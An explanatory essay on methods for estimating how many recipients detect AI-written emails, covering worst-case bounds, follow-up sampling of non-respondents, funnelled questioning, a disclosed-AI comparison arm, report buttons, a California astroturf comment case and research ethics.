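Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the same formula for any survey with missing answers. The width of the range equals the share of missing answers, which is 93.4 percentage points here. A bigger campaign doesn't narrow the range, because new readers stay silent at the same rate as the old ones.

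Statisticians call these limits worst-case bounds. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that they use no assumptions and therefore give the widest range consistent with the data. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a version for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later decided that the results were too wide to be useful and, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), gave up the idea. The economist Manski revived it in 1989.

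Cochran had a point, since nobody needs a formula to learn that between 0.6 and 94 per cent of readers noticed. But the range shows how much of any more precise answer comes from assumptions. The usual assumption is that answers are "missing at random", which here means that silent readers noticed as often as repliers did. That gives 9 per cent, when the true rate in the example is 60. Weaker assumptions give something in between:

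| Assumption about people who notice | Possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% to 94% |
| They reply no more often than others | 9% to 94% |
| They also reply at least a tenth as often as others | 9% to 50% |
| They reply exactly as often as others | 9% |

The third row excludes the true rate because it assumes that people who notice reply at least a tenth as often as others, while in this example they reply only a fifteenth as often. A researcher who thought that assumption was safe would have reported a narrow range that was wrong. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

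A sender who hasn't asked the repliers whether they noticed AI knows even less. Only two of the 66 repliers mention it, but the other 64 may have noticed too, as may the recipients who didn't reply, so the share of recipients who noticed could be anywhere from 0.2 to 100 per cent.

### Questioning some of the people who never replied

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to account for people who don't answer postal surveys. The researcher sends interviewers to a random sample of the non-respondents. Because the sample is random, its answers can represent those of all the non-respondents, however much they differ from the people who replied.

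In the example, 594 of the 934 silent readers noticed the AI, so a random 100 of them should include about 64 who did. The researcher then weights the two groups by their size:

0.066 × 9% + 0.934 × 64% ≈ 60%

The margin of error is about 9 points either way.

Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up sample would answer. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, drop that assumption and apply worst-case bounds to whoever still refuses. In their survey experiment, 536 of 1,980 people didn't finish the second questionnaire. They drew 100 of these at random, offered them four dollars instead of one, and got answers from 72. The follow-up made the range of possible results 3.6 times narrower.

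If 72 of the 100 silent readers answered and 46 of those had noticed, between 46 and 74 of the 100 must have noticed. The detection rate among all readers would be between 44 and 70 per cent, before allowing for chance.

The method fails if too few people answer. In the Braunschweig phishing experiment, fewer than 4 per cent of the people who clicked completed the survey they were offered. If only 4 of the 100 silent readers answered, the range would still be about 90 points wide. Calling 100 people several times and paying them decently is therefore better than sending one email to all 934. The request should also come from someone other than the original sender, because a person who deleted an email as AI slop is likely to delete a questionnaire from the same sender.

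The method also requires what Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability, meaning that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given at first. They warn that asking in a different way, offering payment or waiting a long time can change the answers. For AI detection, the delay matters most. Somebody who only glanced at an email may have forgotten it by the weekend. Suspicion can also grow with time, as it did for the blogger Peter Rukavina, who was touched by a reader's email until he looked into who had sent it. A researcher could question half the sample within a day and the other half after a week to measure how much the delay changes the answers.

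Showing people the email again helps them remember it, but they then read it more carefully than they did the first time because they know a researcher is interested in it. The sender's name and subject line are a safer reminder. The questionnaire also has to ask whether the person read the email at all.

### Asking without suggesting the answer

Asking people "Did you think AI wrote this?" suggests the idea to them. In their University of Michigan paper, Zhu and Molnar describe a May 2021 experiment on this effect. Participants rated how risky it was for someone to do things like eat indoors at a restaurant during the pandemic. When nobody mentioned vaccination, they rated the risk as low as they did for someone they knew was vaccinated. When the researchers prompted them to consider vaccination, without saying whether the person was vaccinated, they became much more critical.

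Psychologists deal with this through funnelled debriefing, in which the questions start open and gradually become specific. Respondents can't go back and change an earlier answer. The next table shows such a sequence with invented results for two groups, one sent AI-written emails and the other human-written emails. Each row gives the share of readers who have raised or confirmed a suspicion of AI by that point.

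| Question | AI-written | Human-written | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did you think of the email? | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| Did anything about it seem unusual? | 22% | 6% | 16 points |
| How do you think the sender wrote it? | 35% | 14% | 21 points |
| While reading, did you wonder whether AI wrote it? | 52% | 33% | 19 points |

Some readers who had a suspicion don't mention it when asked the opening question because they didn't think it was worth mentioning. When asked the last question, others say they were suspicious even though the idea hadn't occurred to them until then, or because they don't want to look gullible. A researcher would report that half the readers noticed if they asked only the last question, but only an eighth if they asked only the first.

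In the invented results, the figure for AI emails rises 17 points between the third question and the fourth, from 35 to 52 per cent, and the figure for human-written emails rises 19 points. The direct question therefore reveals no extra ability to tell the two kinds of email apart. Without the human-written emails for comparison, the rise for AI emails would look like suspicion that recipients had not mentioned earlier.

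At the third question, 14 per cent of recipients suspect AI even when a person wrote the email. If the same share of the AI group would suspect any email, only the other 86 per cent could have become suspicious because of something specific to AI writing. Of every 86 such recipients, 21 did, or 24 per cent.

Human-written emails take a long time to produce. In the Braunschweig experiment by Czybik and colleagues, an expert spent five minutes researching each recipient and two minutes writing, or nearly 12 hours for 100 emails. Several people should share the work, because otherwise recipients may only be reacting to one person's style. The researcher also has to make sure that none of the writers uses ChatGPT.

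Researchers have to decide which open answers count as suspicion of AI, because "It felt automated" could refer to an LLM or to a template with the recipient's name filled in. The people who classify the answers should settle the rules before they start, and they shouldn't know which email each respondent received. Respondents should learn the truth about the emails only after they have answered every question. Otherwise, hindsight may affect their answers, as it probably did in Gressel and colleagues' chat experiment.

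### Adding an arm that discloses the AI

In Kreps and Kriner's 2020 experiment, reply rates alone couldn't show how many state legislators recognised that a letter was written by GPT-3, because nobody knew how often legislators who recognised this would reply. A researcher can estimate that reply rate by telling some recipients that AI wrote the message.

Researchers randomly assign recipients to three arms and send them all the same kind of AI-written email. In the first arm, the email includes a statement that a person wrote it, and the reply rate is *u*. In the second, it includes a statement that AI wrote it, and the reply rate is *c*. In the third, it includes no statement about authorship, as in an ordinary campaign, and the reply rate is *b*.

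Suppose that a share *d* of the people in the arm with no statement detect the AI and then reply as often as people who were told. The rest take the email for human writing and reply as often as people who got the assurance. Then:

*b* = (1 − *d*) × *u* + *d* × *c*

Solving for *d* gives:

*d* = (*u* − *b*) / (*u* − *c*)

If *u* is 16 per cent, *c* is 4 per cent and *b* is 10 per cent, then *d* is 6/12, or 50 per cent. Disclosing the AI to everyone would lower the reply rate by 12 percentage points, and the undisclosed email has already lost 6 of those points. Zhu and Molnar use the same formula for impressions of a sender, with ratings in place of replies.

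The estimate covers people who noticed and stayed silent, and it needs no questionnaire. But it assumes that disclosure has the same effect as detection and that the assurance raises no suspicion of its own. The same reply rates of 16, 4 and 10 per cent imply other detection rates if these assumptions are wrong:

| What is really happening | Share who detected the AI |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 50% |
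| People who work it out themselves feel deceived, and only 1% of them reply | 40% |
| A fifth of recipients overlook the disclosure | 44% |
| The assurance makes a fifth of its readers suspect AI | 60% |
| The assurance charms people, and without it only 13% of believers would reply | 33% |
| Those who notice AI also mind it more, and reply 18 points less often instead of 12 | 33% |

The assurance is the weakest part of the design. Few people begin an email by promising that they typed it themselves, so a recipient may well wonder why this sender does. The assurance is also a lie, because an LLM wrote the text. A researcher can avoid both problems by using the reply rate of a human-written arm as *u*, but then any difference in writing quality distorts the result.

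The possibility in the last row is the hardest to rule out. People who recognise LLM prose may also be sick of it, in which case their reply rate would fall more than average and the formula would overstate their number.

Random error is larger here than in a follow-up sample. With 1,000 people in each arm, the margin of error around the 50 per cent estimate is about 19 percentage points either way, roughly twice the margin from questioning 100 silent readers.

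### What people do when there is a button to press

Many employers add a button to their email program for reporting suspicious messages. The button records suspicion as people read, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. Hydari and colleagues analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that reached 19,341 university employees. On average, employees clicked the link in 12.47 per cent of the emails and reported 5.62 per cent.

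The other 94 per cent include people who never saw the email as well as people who recognised it and deleted it. In the campaigns that tracked opening, employees opened 35 per cent of the emails. If that rate held across all the campaigns, and employees opened every email they reported, they reported about 16 per cent of those they opened. Employees can also report an email after clicking on it, so a click doesn't rule out suspicion.

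Some people report much more readily than others. Employees who had not reported one simulated email reported the next 4.11 per cent of the time. If the overall rate stayed at 5.62 per cent, about 31 per cent of those who had reported the first email must have reported the next. A change in the report rate may therefore reflect who received the emails as much as how suspicious the emails looked.

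Button reports also leave out people who aren't sure. In *When technology is not enough* (2025), a study of an industrial company, employees said they usually pressed the button when they were confident that an email was phishing. Some asked the IT department when in doubt. Everyone interviewed found the button very easy to use, so difficulty using it doesn't explain the missing reports.

These reports concern scams, but an email program could add a second button for suspected AI writing. The disclosed-arm formula would then work with button presses instead of replies. Suppose people press the button for 1 per cent of human-written emails, 4 per cent of undisclosed AI emails and 10 per cent of disclosed ones. The estimated detection rate for undisclosed AI emails is (4 − 1) / (10 − 1), or 33 per cent, although people pressed the button for only 4 per cent of them. However, the button would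 remind people of AI every time they opened an email, so they would probably suspect it more often than people without the button.

### Asking the named senders

A recipient can also write to the named sender and ask whether they sent the message. Asking doesn't itself test the recipient's ability to judge the message, but recipients can use the answers to score their own guesses.

Southern California's air regulator tried this after its board voted 7 to 5 in June 2025 against rules to phase down gas heaters. The regulator had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most proposals get fewer than ten comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. The regulator's staff had already become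 suspicious. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, one email thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule his agency had written.

Staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments, and five answered. Two had sent their comments and three knew nothing about them. The regulator said five answers were too few to draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

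Only five of the 172 people answered the agency's question, and three of them said they had not sent their comments. If all 167 people who didn't answer had sent theirs, 2 per cent of the 172 comments were unauthorised. If none of them had, the share was 99 per cent. Assuming that the silent people resemble the five who answered would give 60 per cent, or some 12,000 unauthorised comments, but there is no good reason to do so. People who had never heard of the rules might have taken the question for a scam, and people who did comment might have seen no need to confirm it.

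The agency would have learned more by picking 50 names at random and calling them until 40 had answered. If 24 of those 40 had known nothing about their comments, the share of unauthorised comments among the 50 would have been between 48 and 68 per cent, depending on the 10 people who did not answer.

Even a complete set of answers wouldn't show who wrote the comments, because residents would confirm a letter they had agreed to send even if an LLM had drafted it, and deny one that somebody else had put their name on even if a lobbyist had typed it. To learn about AI use, the agency would also have had to ask who chose the wording. CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI for personalising messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency also examined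 the emails' language and metadata and didn't definitively conclude that AI had generated them. State lawmakers have asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

An ordinary reply, like a verification request, can reveal that the named sender didn't send the message. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the named constituents hadn't sent them and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. Takemura reports that CiviClick is also facing scrutiny over those emails.

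### Consent, time and trust

All of these field tests use other people's time, usually without asking. In the 2020 experiment, legislators' offices answered about 5,300 letters from invented constituents. If each answer took five minutes, the offices spent about 440 hours replying, in addition to the time they spent reading the letters.

Daniel Linville, who chairs the technology committee in West Virginia's House of Delegates, objected to this. In Erickson's column, he complains that many state legislators share a small staff or have none, and that he and others spent time on constituents who turned out to be fake. Erickson wrongly says AI wrote all the letters, but a letter that a student wrote in the name of an invented constituent takes up just as much of a legislator's time. Erickson gives only Linville's side, including his complaint that Kreps had not answered his questions.

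The best defence of such experiments is that legislators need to know whether somebody could fool them, and that a warning would change how they read their mail. These reasons justify withholding the timing and exact purpose, but not inventing constituents if real ones would agree to sign the letters, or leaving people's questions unanswered after the data have been collected.

The Braunschweig experiment shows how institutional approval and other safeguards can replace individual consent. The university's administration and its personnel council, an elected body that represents staff, approved the training. Employees couldn't opt out, but they received the warning and the closing message. Czybik and colleagues read every email before it went out and removed four. They argue that the added risk was minimal because staff would have received test emails anyway. That argument wouldn't apply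 to a study that emailed strangers, where no employer has a duty to train anyone.

Protecting privacy can conflict with counting silent people. Czybik and colleagues recorded clicks anonymously so that nobody could be punished for failing the test, but this also made it impossible to identify and question those who hadn't clicked. One solution is to follow up with a sample of all recipients and ask them whether they clicked or replied.

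Researchers also have to consider how their experiments affect trust. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told Planning Magazine that the more AI comments people submit, "the less credible all comments in general will become". An experiment that sends fake letters adds to this problem, and debriefing the recipients may too. A legislator who learns that five letters came from invented constituents may take the next letter less seriously, even if a real constituent wrote it. Withholding the truth isn't a good alternative, since recipients may learn it from a newspaper, which can go badly, as the Reddit experiment shows.

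### A specification for one study

A sound study could use a sender who has a real reason to write. Suppose that a professional association wants to invite members to speak at its meetings. Months earlier, 3,000 members have joined a research panel and agreed to receive some emails whose full purpose they will learn later. They may be a little more alert than other people, but they will have had plenty of time to forget about it. The study then runs as follows:

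1. The association randomly assigns the members to three arms of 1,000. One arm gets invitations written by 20 people without AI, another gets invitations written by a current LLM, and the third gets LLM invitations that disclose this in the first line. The writers and the LLM work from the same facts about each member. At seven minutes each, the human-written emails take about 117 hours.
2. A real employee signs every invitation, answers the replies and honours any offer that a member accepts. Each member gets only one email.
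3. Two days later, independent researchers contact a random 400 people from the human-written arm and 400 from the undisclosed AI arm, whether or not they replied. They pay for five minutes of questions about a recent email, starting with whether the person read it and moving from open questions to specific ones. They also ask 100 people in the disclosed arm whether they saw the disclosure.
4. The researchers choose 50 people at random from those in each of the two main arms who haven't answered, offer them more money and telephone them. If 300 of the 400 answered at first and 36 of these 50 answer now, only 7 per cent of each arm remains unknown (28 per cent of the missing quarter). The worst-case range is then about 7 points wide for each arm.
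5. The main result, which the researchers commit to in advance, is the share of readers who say that AI wrote the email before any question has mentioned AI. They report it for both arms, along with the difference. If half the members read their invitation, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points either way. The reply rates of the three arms give a second, rougher estimate through the disclosed-arm formula, with the human-written arm supplying *u*.
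6. Within two weeks, everyone learns which email was part of the study and whether AI wrote it, including those who never answered anything. The message names a person who will answer questions, and members can have their data deleted.
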